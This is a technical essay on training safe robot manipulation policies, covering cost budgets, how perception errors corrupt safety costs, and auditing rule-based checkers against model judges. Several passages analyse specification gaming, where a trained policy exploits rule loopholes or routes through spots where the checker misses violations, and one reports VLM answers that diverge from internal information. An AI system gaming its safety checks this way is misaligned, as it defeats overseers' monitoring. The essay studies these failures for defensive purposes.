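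The training scenes also mattered. Training on simple one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements raised the cost of finding an object from 1.85 to 5.01. Similarly, a policy probably wouldn't learn the cup rule unless its training scenes often included cups of water near laptops.

In its general form, the method gives each rule its own budget and multiplier. The training equations in SafeVLA, however, add the five costs together and use one multiplier for the total. This allows an improvement on one rule to make up for a lack of improvement on another:

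| Violation | Reward only | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Total | 12.010 | 1.770 |

The last three kinds of violation add up to only 0.49 in the reward-only column. A policy could leave them unchanged and still meet a budget of 20% of the total, about 2.4, by avoiding corners and blind spots. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from the equivalent of 4 violations in 200 attempts to 13, though with such small numbers this may be chance. Separate budgets would still be safer for rare but serious hazards, but each one needs enough violations in training for the multiplier to respond.

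All five predicates depend on contact or on an object being disturbed, so carrying a cup of water above a laptop would add no training cost. A rule against this would be easy to add in a simulator, which has exact object positions and can store whether a cup is full.

Exact facts remove perception errors from the cost, but the policy still acts on camera images and, after training, has no access to the simulator's list of objects. Correct training costs won't help if it doesn't recognise a laptop in a real kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces, the cost of picking up an object rose from 0.37 to 1.82, even though the predicates were the same. That is still well below the reward-only policy's cost in normal colours. The group also demonstrated a picking task on a real two-armed robot but reported no violation rate.

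### Costs from perception

Some of SafeVLA's successors rely less on the simulator. *SafeDojo* uses a video model that predicts what the camera would record if the robot carried out a proposed motion. A small network estimates the probability of contact at each step, and these estimates become the costs. The network learned from 1,500 simulated attempts, half of them with collisions, so its labels still came from a simulator.

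In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, the resulting policy succeeded without a collision in 53.25% of attempts, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method. With obstacles farther away along the route, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. The labels record only whether the arm touched an obstacle, so a cup held 1 cm from a laptop would count as safe.

Tayal and Nambi come closer to costs from perception. The weighted sum of their VLM's scores gives each image a severity ρ. The system also needs one yes-or-no label per attempt, recording whether anything unsafe happened. It uses these labels to fit two numbers, a and b, that convert the severity into a margin:

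margin = −(aρ + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = −4, for example, a severity of 6 gives a margin of +1 and a severity of 10 gives −1. Unlike the cup rule's margin, these values aren't distances. Across five sets of simulated tasks, the method reduced costs by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised violation-free success by 13 percentage points. The method needs the VLM only during training.

Fan and colleagues used explicit rules but no cost budget. They checked the simulator's records of 1,600 attempts by an existing VLA against temporal-logic formulas. From these attempts they made 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe success from the same starting state, and trained the VLA to prefer the safe one. The share of attempts that met every rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

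None of these systems trains a VLA on costs computed from a perceived 3D scene graph. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University has most of the parts needed to do this. A VLM turns objects and relations into constraint predicates, and depth images locate them in 3D. But the project uses the predicates for a safety filter on a VLA, not for training it.

Part of the reason may be that simulators already provide the true graph. Speed is another obstacle. SafeVLA's shorter training runs took 15 million steps. VIRF's perception needed 168 seconds per scene, so building a new graph at every step would take about 80 years on one machine. The tracking system on the four-legged robot processes 7.5 frames a second, which would reduce the time to 23 days, and several machines could share the work. Costs computed from perceived graphs would be most useful for training on real robots or recorded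 video, where no simulator can supply the true graph.

### Meeting the letter of a rule

A policy that maximises reward gains nothing by staying farther from the laptop than the cost requires. If the shortest route runs past the laptop, training tends to produce a path that keeps the cup just over 0.15 m away. At 0.151 m, every cost shape based on the cup rule gives zero, but a 2 mm position error can break the rule.

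The details of a formula can leave other openings:

- If the rule has only Near, the policy can carry the cup 0.20 m above the keyboard.
- If it applies only to held objects, the policy can put the cup down beside the laptop, and the cost stops when the gripper opens.
- If it applies only to containers of liquid, the policy can pour the water out first.

Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, so none of these requires an intention to cheat. An engineer may notice the gap in the rule only after training.

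A low cost can mean that the robot took a safer path or that the attempt ended before it reached its goal, as *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out in its tests of SafeVLA's trained policies. The paper therefore reports task success and the length of each attempt alongside the cost. For the cup, an engineer could also record the smallest gap and the highest speed near the laptop, since a count of violations includes neither.

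A wider zone in training can give the policy some room for error. If the cost starts at 0.20 m but the rule is checked at 0.15 m, a policy that learns to follow the training boundary has 5 cm to spare. But the arm may have to take longer routes, and on a crowded table there may be no route that avoids the cost.

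## How perception errors become wrong costs

A training zone that starts 5 cm early allows for small position errors, but it doesn't help when the graph is missing the laptop. The cup rule depends on several facts, and an error in any of them can change the cost the policy receives.

### Five facts behind one violation

Suppose the cup is 0.11 m from the laptop and the required gap is 0.15 m. A checker reports the violation only if it gets five things right:

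- The graph has a node for the cup.
- The cup's node has the attribute "contains liquid".
- The graph has a node for the laptop.
- The laptop's label counts as electronic.
- The computed gap is below 0.15 m.

If each of the five facts is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the checker reports 0.9⁵ = 59% of violations and misses 41%. To report 90% of them, it would need each to be right about 98% of the time.

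Real errors are rarely independent. The checker would report 90% of violations if all five errors always occurred together, for example in the same dark frames, but only 50% if no two ever did.

Calculating the chance of detecting a hazard requires recall, the share of real objects and relations that the system finds. *ConceptGraphs* reports precision instead, with raters accepting 71% of the nodes and 88% of the edges. Multiplying these figures for two objects and the relation between them (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.88 = 44%) doesn't give the chance of detection, because precision leaves out the objects and relations that the system missed.

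Precision also changes with how common violations are. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for medical tests, and it works equally well for a safety checker:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If a checker reports 59% of violations and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of safe steps, its precision (the share of its alarms that are real violations) depends on how common violations are. Precision is 71% if 2% of steps have a violation, and 97% if 20% do. The checker misses 41% of violations in both cases.

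### Noise in the measured gap

Suppose the measured gap has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 m. Independent errors of about 0.02 m in the positions of the cup and the laptop would produce an error of this size. A true gap of 0.11 m is 0.04 m below the 0.15 m threshold, or 1.33 standard deviations, so the checker reports the violation in 91% of frames. When the true gap is just under 0.15 m, it reports the violation in only half.

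To detect 95% of violations at the boundary, the checker needs a buffer of 1.645 × 0.03 = 0.049 m, because 95% of values in a normal distribution lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. The buffer raises the checker's threshold to about 0.20 m.

| True gap | Reported with a threshold of 0.15 m | Reported with a threshold of 0.20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 m (violation) | 91% | 99.9% |
| Just under 0.15 m (violation) | 50% | 95% |
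| 0.18 m (safe) | 16% | 75% |
| 0.20 m (safe) | 5% | 50% |
| 0.25 m (safe) | Under 0.1% | 5% |

The buffer also leaves the cup less room on the table. For a laptop 0.22 m deep and 0.32 m wide, it increases the area that the cup's centre must avoid from 0.39 to 0.51 m². If the laptop is in the middle of a 1.2 by 0.8 m table, that is 53% of the surface instead of 41%. The cup now needs a gap of 0.48 m instead of 0.38 m to pass between two devices.

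Noise has a different effect on a graded cost, such as the depth of the measured violation. At a true gap of 0.11 m, the average cost is 0.041 m, close to the correct 0.04 m because errors in each direction nearly cancel. At 0.15 m, the correct cost is zero, but the average is 0.012 m because half the measurements are too low and the rest give a cost of zero, which doesn't offset them. A policy trained on this cost therefore has a small incentive to stay farther away than the rule requires.

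### False alarms add up

Even a low false-alarm rate per pair of objects can produce frequent false alarms across a whole scene. If the checker raises a false alarm for a given pair in 0.5% of frames, independently of the other pairs, a scene with 20 objects and 190 pairs has at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.995¹⁹⁰ = 61% of frames.

Testing only the pairs that the rule covers sharply reduces false alarms. Two containers of liquid and three electronic devices make six pairs, which produce a false alarm in 1 − 0.995⁶ = 3% of frames. At ten frames a second, there is still a false alarm about every 3.4 seconds, and a filter that stops the arm each time would make the robot nearly useless.

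### Errors that last

The effect of a missed violation depends on whether the error persists across frames. Suppose a violation lasts ten frames and the checker has a 40% chance of missing it in any given frame. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing it in all ten is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If the error comes from a wrong label that lasts for the whole attempt, the probability is 40%.

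Errors that change from frame to frame are therefore easier to handle. A checker could wait for two reports in a row before it acts. For one pair, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% per frame to 0.0025% for any two consecutive frames, and the checker would still catch about 95% of ten-frame violations. Waiting doesn't help when the graph labels a placemat "laptop" throughout, because that error produces a report in every frame.

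Scene graphs tend to make label errors last, since *ConceptGraphs* and similar systems merge many views into one stored object with one name.

Fresh and lasting errors produce the same average training cost. With fresh errors, a ten-frame violation receives a cost of about 6 in every attempt. With lasting errors, it receives 10 in 60% of attempts and 0 in the rest, which also averages 6. But the resulting policies can differ. Fresh errors weaken the penalty everywhere. If lasting errors depend on appearance, for instance because the software labels black laptops "folder", training could produce a policy that keeps water away from silver laptops but not black ones.

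### Old measurements

Delay adds an error that grows with speed. A cup moving at 0.25 m/s is 0.25 m from where a one-second-old graph places it, so the graph could give a gap of 0.30 m when the real gap is 0.05 m.

*Probabilistic Scene Graphs* (Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which *ConceptGraphs* and Kimera, an earlier mapping system, took 0.7 to 4.7 seconds to process a frame. A cup moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 0.18 to 1.2 m in that time. The paper's own system took about 30 to 50 milliseconds indoors, during which the cup would move about 1 cm. But its input is an already labeled 3D point cloud, so a real robot would also need time to label the points.

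Software can avoid most of the delay for an object in the gripper, such as a cup, by calculating its position from the arm's joint sensors, which are much faster than a camera pipeline. Those sensors can't detect that someone has just pushed a laptop or filled a cup.

In training, a delay can also assign a cost to the wrong step. If costs arrive a second late and the software takes ten steps a second, the policy receives the penalty ten steps after the violation, when the cup may already be moving away. If the attempt ends within that second, the cost may never arrive.

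### A budget measured with errors

Let v be the true share of steps with a violation, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate per step. The checker reports a share (1 − m) of the violating steps and a share f of the safe ones, so the measured cost per step is

c = (1 − m)v + f(1 − v)

Training keeps this measured cost at or below the budget d. Setting c ≤ d and collecting the terms in v gives

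(1 − m − f)v ≤ d − f

and, if 1 − m − f is positive,

v ≤ (d − f) / (1 − m − f)

A policy can therefore meet the budget with a true violation rate as high as the value on the right. With d = 0.02, f = 0.005 and m = 0.41, that value is 0.015/0.585 = 0.026, which is 28% over the intended limit. The next table keeps the budget at 0.02 and varies the error rates.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Highest true violation rate |
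|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.41 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.158 |
| 0.41 | 0.03 | None: the budget is unattainable |

False alarms partly offset misses because they use up some of the budget. But when f is larger than d, even a policy that never breaks the rule exceeds the budget. This can happen easily, since a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for each of six pairs gives the 3% in the last row. The multiplier λ then rises after every batch, and the task reward counts for less and less. The policy may learn to end attempts early or avoid any scene that contains both a cup and a laptop.

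Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. According to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the method fails when the test is equally likely to be positive for people with and without the disease. For the checker, this happens when 1 − m = f, because its reports then contain no information about violations.

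An engineer who knows both error rates can also use the equation to correct the budget. To keep true violations at 2% with m = 0.41 and f = 0.005, the measured budget should be 0.59 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0167. With f = 0.03 it should be 0.041, which makes the target attainable again. This correction works only if the error rates stay the same during training.

### How training can increase the miss rate

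The error rates may change with the policy because the policy affects what the camera records. In the earlier example, the shortcut past the laptop had a reward of 10 and a true cost of 10, and the detour had a reward of 9 and no cost. Suppose the multiplier λ is 0.2 and there are now two shortcuts, and on one of them a cereal box partly hides the laptop from the camera.

| Route | Miss rate | Measured cost | Reward minus 0.2 × cost |
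|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with the laptop in clear view | 10% | 9 | 8.2 |
| Shortcut with the laptop partly hidden | 90% | 1 | 9.8 |
| Detour | – | 0 | 9.0 |

Training favours the shortcut with the hidden laptop, although both shortcuts break the rule equally often. If the miss rate were 41% on both, each shortcut would score 10 − 0.2 × 5.9 = 8.8, and training would favour the detour. An uneven miss rate can therefore do more damage than a moderately high but uniform one. A robot with a wrist camera could also lower its measured cost by tilting the camera away from the laptop.

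An engineer who measured a 41% miss rate before training would calculate a worst-case violation rate of 2.6%. If the trained policy spends its time where the miss rate is 90%, the worst case is 15.8%.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a simple version of this problem. The agent's training score depends on a measure of cleanliness, which it can improve by covering dirt instead of taking it to a bin. Random exploration finds this easily because covering dirt takes one action, while proper cleaning requires finding the dirt, picking it up, carrying it and depositing it. The proposed fix adds a cost for every step in which the agent covers dirt, and another if it still holds dirt at the end. The fix needs a reliable signal that the agent is covering dirt. A gridworld can supply one, but a robot would have to detect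 that its own movement had hidden the laptop.

A more general precaution is to remeasure the checker's misses after training, using steps from the new policy. People or a separate tracking system could review a random sample of the steps that the checker passed. If 300 such steps contain no violation, the share of passed steps with a missed violation is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. A sample collected before training wouldn't support that conclusion about the new policy.

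### Studies of learning with wrong labels

Most of the closest research concerns rewards rather than costs. In logic-guided learning, a reward machine is an automaton, much like the earlier one with the states "carrying", "done" and "failed", that rewards the policy as it completes parts of a task. If the software wrongly reports that the cup is above the sink, an ordinary reward machine moves to "done" and stays there.

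Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, have the learner infer the machine's true state. Some of their methods predict this state directly instead of deciding separately whether each symbol is true. This could help when a predicate is unclear in one image but earlier events indicate the likely state.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that also learns the reward machine itself from unreliable event reports. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each event is, given the sensor output, and assigns a probability to each state of the machine. It learns a new machine whenever an attempt doesn't seem to fit the current one. Across several noise levels, Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods with handwritten machines and better than one that used a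 recurrent neural network as memory.

These results leave open what happens when the training cost is wrong. In Parac and colleagues' set-up, the environment still correctly signals whether an attempt succeeded or failed. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the model that interprets events may make mistakes, but the reward comes from the true labels. In both cases, the policy has to act on poor perception, but its training signal is at least partly correct.

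*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does corrupt the training signal, but for a language model that writes code. In the table, a false pass (a wrong program that the verifier accepts) corresponds to a missed violation, and a false fail corresponds to a false alarm. The scores are the highest average unit-test rewards reached in training.

| False fails | False passes | Peak reward |
|---|---|---|
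| 5% | 5% | 0.892 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.896 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.878 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.869 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.781 |

The small drop in reward at error rates up to 30% is weak evidence that verifier errors do little harm. The model still reached 0.781 when both error rates were 50%, which makes the verdicts random, so reliable verdicts added only about 0.11 to the reward. Almost all the runs also used the same random seed. And because the experiment set the error rates, the model couldn't raise them by finding the kinds of program that the verifier judged badly, as a robot policy might with situations that its verifier misjudges.

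Studies of learned safety costs often leave out label errors. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) takes its labels from the benchmark's cost function so that labelling mistakes don't affect the comparison. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) corrects a tendency to underestimate costs, but assumes noise-free human feedback. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost from attempts that people marked as undesirable, and reports that the method still works when some of those attempts were safe. Those errors are like false alarms, so the result doesn't cover hazards that nobody marked.

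Even when perception is correct, the network that predicts future cost during training may underestimate it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost to counter this. Its method kept a simulated running robot within its limits throughout training. But if perception misses a laptop and no cost is recorded, even a perfect prediction of the recorded costs will be too low.

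### Keeping a belief about position

A conventional scene graph stores one position for each object, so a node based on a single distant glimpse looks as certain as one based on many close views. Ali and colleagues' system, from September 2026, stores a probability distribution for each object. Each node has an average position μ, a matrix Σ that describes how far the object extends in each direction, and a count κ of the 3D points measured on it. The uncertainty in the object's position is Σ/κ, which shrinks as the software collects more points.

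Points spread evenly over the laptop's 0.22 m depth have a standard deviation of 0.064 m. The standard deviation of the laptop's estimated centre is 0.064/√4 = 0.032 m with four points and 0.006 m with 100. When the system merges observations, it weights each by its number of points. If 900 points put the centre at x = 0.51 m and a glimpse with 100 points puts it at 0.61 m, the merged estimate is 0.52 m, compared with 0.56 m for a plain average.

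This formula treats every point as separate evidence. If the software's estimate of the camera's position is off by 5 cm, all the points shift together, and with 10,000 points the formula would give an uncertainty below 1 mm around the wrong position. The system re-estimates the camera's path as it runs, which should reduce such errors but can't remove them all.

The next table compares the system with *ConceptGraphs* in three simulated buildings. Position error is the average distance between the estimated and true centres of matched objects.

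| Building | *ConceptGraphs*: position error, recall | Ali and colleagues: position error, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 0.21 m, 23% | 0.06 m, 79% |
| Office | 0.26 m, 24% | 0.11 m, 79% |
| Subway | 0.82 m, 65% | 0.55 m, 97% |

When Ali and colleagues removed only the belief from their system, the error in the subway rose from 0.55 to 1.21 m. On a recording made in and around their own building, the error rose from 0.05 to 0.21 m and recall fell from 92% to 62%. Keeping track of the evidence behind each node therefore helps even when the only goal is a good map.

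The remaining errors are large for the cup rule. If they are equally likely in every direction, an average 3D error of 0.06 m corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 m along one axis. Detecting 95% of violations at the boundary would require a buffer of about 6 cm to cover error in the laptop's position alone. The figures exclude objects that were too far from their true position to count as matches.

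A safety checker could use the belief to calculate the probability that a gap is too small. If the measured gap is 0.16 m and the standard deviation is 0.03 m, the chance that the true gap is below 0.15 m is roughly 37%. Training could then assign that step a cost of 0.37 instead of zero. If the probabilities are accurate on average, the total cost is too. Ali and colleagues tested the graph only on finding objects and navigation, so its effect on safety costs is unknown.

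Their definition of a probabilistic scene graph allows uncertainty about everything in the graph, but the working system treats labels and objects' existence as certain. In the simulated buildings, the labels came from the simulator. On a real robot, if a laptop were labelled "folder", the system would estimate its position carefully but give it no chance of being electronic. In the example with five facts, perfect positions would raise the detection rate only from 59% to 0.9⁴ = 66%. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues, 2026) lists carrying uncertainty from learned perception through the layers of a map among the field's open challenges.

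### Estimating when a spatial answer is wrong

When relations come from a VLM, a second program can estimate whether to trust each answer. In *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, Imran and Lee (2026) ask a VLM where one object is relative to another, then use a separate detector to draw boxes around both. A small classifier estimates the probability that the answer is right from four signals: whether the boxes match the answer, how much they overlap, the detector's confidence, and the VLM's confidence.

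The test used 312 images and two older models, BLIP-2 and CLIP, which were right only about half the time. AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.674 for BLIP-2 and 0.583 for CLIP; random guessing would give 0.5. At the main setting for BLIP-2, 76.9% of the accepted answers were right, but the classifier accepted only 26.1% of all right answers.

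Imran and Lee also used the estimates to remove doubtful edges from a scene graph. The table gives the BLIP-2 results.

| Target accuracy | Accuracy of the remaining edges | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
| 70% | 76.8% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 12.2% |

The abstract reports a better result, 78.3% accuracy with 68.2% of edges kept, which doesn't match these figures.

Removing edges can make a safety checker worse, because a checker that treats missing edges as false will miss a hazard whenever the classifier removes a correct hazard edge. Marking doubtful edges "unknown" would prevent this, but at the 80% target nearly nine in ten edges would be unknown, and the robot would constantly be stopping or asking. A checker could instead keep every possible hazard and use the classifier's confidence to decide which to check again.

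The method also depends on the detector. If the detector misses an object, there are no boxes to compare with the VLM's answer. The geometry comes from two-dimensional boxes and can also be wrong. In one example, a cat is above a toilet, but the VLM answers "left" and the boxes give "right". The classifier correctly flags the VLM's answer as unreliable, but a checker would still lack the correct relation.

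### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. An engineer runs the model on calibration examples with known answers, records the probability it gives each correct label, and chooses a cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities meet.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.30 and the model's probabilities for an object are 0.45 for "folder", 0.40 for "laptop" and 0.10 for "tray". The set is then {folder, laptop}. A cautious checker applies the cup rule because the set includes an electronic device, while a checker that used only the top label would miss the hazard.

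In *Conformal Prediction and MLLM aided Uncertainty Quantification in Scene Graph Generation* (2025), Nag, Ghosh and colleagues applied conformal prediction to five systems that build scene graphs from ordinary photographs. They aimed to produce sets of possible labels that included the right object label 95% of the time and the right relation 90% of the time. On average, the object sets had four or five of the 150 possible labels, and the relation sets had 14 to 17 of the 50 possible relations.

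Combining the candidate labels for two objects and their relation produced sets of 817 to 972 possible triplets per pair. A VLM then removed implausible ones, such as "hand covered in boat", which left 389 to 464. These sets contained the true triplet 75% to 80% of the time, below the paper's guarantee of 85.5%. The formula for that guarantee accounts for errors on only one of the two objects. Including both gives 81% if the errors are independent, which is still higher than the systems achieved. Nag and colleagues suggest that the training and test images may differ too much for the method's assumptions to hold.

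With hundreds of possible triplets for each pair, a cautious checker would find a hazard almost everywhere. Applying the method only to facts the rule depends on would be more practical. For "is this object electronic?", the set can only be {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}, where {yes, no} means "unknown".

The guarantee also requires new data to resemble the calibration data, and a change of policy can break that condition. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. In the paper's simulation, an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimates a set of possible positions from each image, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe for all of them. The calibration images came from an aircraft that acted at random, but a shielded aircraft visits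 different positions. The paper therefore leaves the safety guarantee to future work and suggests collecting new calibration data with the shield running, then repeating the process.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates how often the perception system gives each output in each true state. These rates don't depend on how often a policy visits the state. Because the data are limited, the method uses a range for each rate and calculates the worst case within those ranges.

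Their worked example can describe a mug with unknown contents. Suppose the probability that it is empty is between 40% and 60%. The software reports "empty" for 70% to 90% of empty mugs and 20% to 40% of full ones. After one report of "empty", the lowest possible probability is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

and the highest, calculated the same way, is 87%. If the shield requires at least 60% confidence that the mug is empty, it blocks the arm from moving the mug near the laptop.

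Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches on the taxiway task, with 200 simulated runs for each setting. A run is stuck when the shield blocks every action. These are the results at each method's lowest failure rate:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Ranges of error rates | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The conformal shield prevents more failures mainly because it stops nearly every run. An arm holding a cup of water can usually stay still safely, so a pause of a few seconds may be acceptable, but getting stuck in most attempts is not.

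The interval shield's formal guarantee also weakens with time. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guarantee for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An arm that takes ten steps a second completes those 20 steps in two seconds. The worst-case calculation was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344. A table with a moving cup, several devices and unknown contents would have many more states.

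## Whether explicit predicates are easier to audit than model judges

Failure rates like these describe how a checker behaves on average. After an accident, someone also has to find out why it allowed one particular motion, and then correct the fault without creating new ones. This work, auditing, involves five tasks:

- reproducing a verdict from the same inputs
- finding which part of the system failed
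- testing a rule on chosen cases, such as a full cup at 0.14 m and at 0.16 m
- changing one rule without changing the others
- finding hazards that nobody listed

Written predicates should help with the first four, but a model judge has the advantage in the last. How much the predicates help depends on where the system gets its facts.

### One spill, two records

Suppose the arm carries an opaque cup past the laptop at a gap of 0.11 m, jolts, and spills water on the keyboard. The cup rule requires 0.15 m, so the checker should have stopped the arm. A checker built on predicates could have logged the following:

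| Item | Logged value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Held object | Cup | Cup |
| Cup contains liquid | False | True |
| Laptop is electronic | True | True |
| Gap | 0.11 m | 0.11 m |
| Result of the cup rule | Holds | Broken by 0.04 m |

The wet keyboard shows that the cup contained liquid, so the second entry is wrong. An auditor can change that entry to "true" and run the formula again. The result becomes "broken by 0.04 m", which confirms that the wrong entry was enough to cause the wrong verdict. The test takes seconds and doesn't require the robot or the vision model.

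Changing one entry at a time doesn't always work. Suppose the graph had also placed the laptop's edge 6 cm too far away, so that the logged gap was 0.17 m. If the auditor corrects only the contents, the rule is still satisfied by 0.02 m, and if they correct only the gap, the cup is still listed as "empty". The result changes only when they correct both.

Real failures can have this structure. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that has to turn a key with one hand while pushing a door with the other. In 119 failed attempts, the hands acted at different times and the push was also too weak. In replays of those attempts, correcting only the timing opened the door in three cases, and lowering only the force needed opened it in none. Making both changes opened it in all 119.

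The auditor can't tell why the recorded contents were wrong from the values in the formula alone. The log should also include the image behind each attribute, the time it was taken and the version of the VLM that read it. It should distinguish "the cup is empty" from "the image contained no evidence of liquid".

A model judge's record of the same spill would instead contain the camera images, the prompt, the verdict "Safe", and perhaps a sentence such as "The arm is moving a mug across the table with enough room around the laptop." An auditor couldn't tell from that sentence whether the model treated the mug as empty, accepted 11 cm as enough room, or failed to treat water near a laptop as a hazard. The auditor could ask the model whether the mug contains liquid, but the answer to a new prompt may not reflect what produced the first verdict.

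Reproducing the judge's verdict requires the same model weights, images, prompt and random seed. If the judge is a hosted model that its supplier has replaced, nobody can run it again. An auditor who wants to reproduce the predicate system's attribute "contains liquid" has the same problem, but can still recompute the result from the logged facts.

### Whether a judge's explanation gives the real cause

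A model judge would be much easier to audit if its explanations reliably described what led to its verdicts, but Bonin and colleagues provide some evidence against assuming this, from the same lock task. They had caused each failure themselves, so they knew which hand was late. They gave Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open VLM, two images from each attempt and asked, in three different wordings, whether a particular hand had acted too late.

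They also fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, to test whether those numbers contained the answer. The scores below measure how well each method distinguished attempts where the hand was late from attempts where the push was too weak, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

| Source of the answer | Key hand late | Pushing hand late |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's internal state | 0.987 | 0.984 |
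| Model's answer, best wording | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| Model's answer, middle wording | 0.497 | 0.604 |
| Model's answer, worst wording | 0.468 | 0.368 |

The model almost always contained the information, but whether its answer reflected that information depended on the wording. The model computes its "yes" or "no" from a weighted sum of its internal numbers, and those weights were nearly orthogonal to the probe's (cosine similarities of −0.010 and 0.020).

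This result comes from one small model on one simulated task, with "yes" or "no" answers rather than free explanations. It is still relevant to the spill, because if the judge's output is that it found no liquid in the mug, the auditor can't conclude that the model lacked the information. Another wording of the question might have produced the opposite answer.

Someone with access to a judge's weights could audit it with probes, for example by fitting one for "contains liquid" on images of full and empty cups. This would make a hidden property measurable, but it would establish only that the information is present in the judge. The judge's verdict may not depend on that information, as the answers about the late hand show.

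### SENTINEL: logic in place of a judge

Several safety benchmarks for robot planners, including SafeAgentBench, use a model to decide whether a plan is safe. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that model with temporal logic. It tests a planner at three levels, so an auditor can tell whether a failure began with a misunderstood rule, an unsafe plan or an unsafe movement.

At the semantic level, a language model translates safety rules from English into linear temporal logic. One of the rules is very close to the cup rule:

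G not NextTo(liquid, sophisticated electronics)

Software compares each translation with a formula that experts wrote, looking for a sequence of states that one allows and the other forbids. If there is no such sequence, the two formulas are equivalent, even if they are worded differently.

At the plan level, the model writes a list of intermediate goals, and the checker tests them against the expert formulas. This check can reveal that a plan never turns the oven off, but it can't confirm that the oven is far enough from a paper towel, because the plan contains no positions.

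At the trajectory level, a simulator carries out the actions. A model can choose different actions when given the same prompt, so Zhan and colleagues ran each task five times. Software merges runs with the same starting state into a tree and checks it against rules written in computation tree logic (CTL), which adds "on every path" and "on some path" to the time operators. When a rule fails, the checker returns the path that broke it.

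The table gives the results for the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested at all three levels.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

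These models are now more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current planners. The separation between levels is more useful because it reveals differences that a single safety score for the planner wouldn't. Almost all of GPT-5's translation errors were in rules that forbid a state, like the cup rule. It translated 36.7% of these correctly, compared with 99.3% of rules about the order of events. An engineer who knew this would review the rules that forbid a state by hand and could mostly leave the ordering rules alone.

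The drop in safety from plans to runs is harder to interpret. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of it to low-level actions and to controllers without their own safety checks. But the plans came from 91 tasks in one simulator and the runs from 211 scenes in another, so the drop doesn't measure how much safety is lost between planning and movement.

The returned paths are more convincing because each one concerns a single run. In one run, the plan had looked safe, but the robot caused a collision when it opened an overhead cabinet while holding a wine bottle. The researchers followed the path backwards and traced the collision to the robot picking up the bottle before opening the cabinet. They also noted that reversing the order might not help, since the open door could then block the way to the bottle.

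In another case, GPT-5 attempted 20 tasks that involved carrying a lit candle, and none of its 100 runs was both safe and successful. One path led past a towel, so the researchers added a check that puts the candle out when something flammable comes into view. When they reran that scene, the robot obeyed the fire rule. The change still failed on most of the candle tasks, partly because the towel or paper was outside the camera's view and partly because the robot broke other rules, such as those on collisions. Putting out the candle would also defeat the purpose of a task that needs it for light.

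Saved runs can be retested quickly. Checking 100 runs as a merged tree took 0.82 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for checking them one by one, and a test with 500 rules took about 1.07 seconds. An engineer could therefore change the distance in one rule, retest every saved run and list which verdicts changed. With a model judge, changing one sentence of the prompt could alter verdicts on unrelated hazards, and the engineer would have to run the model on every case again to find out.

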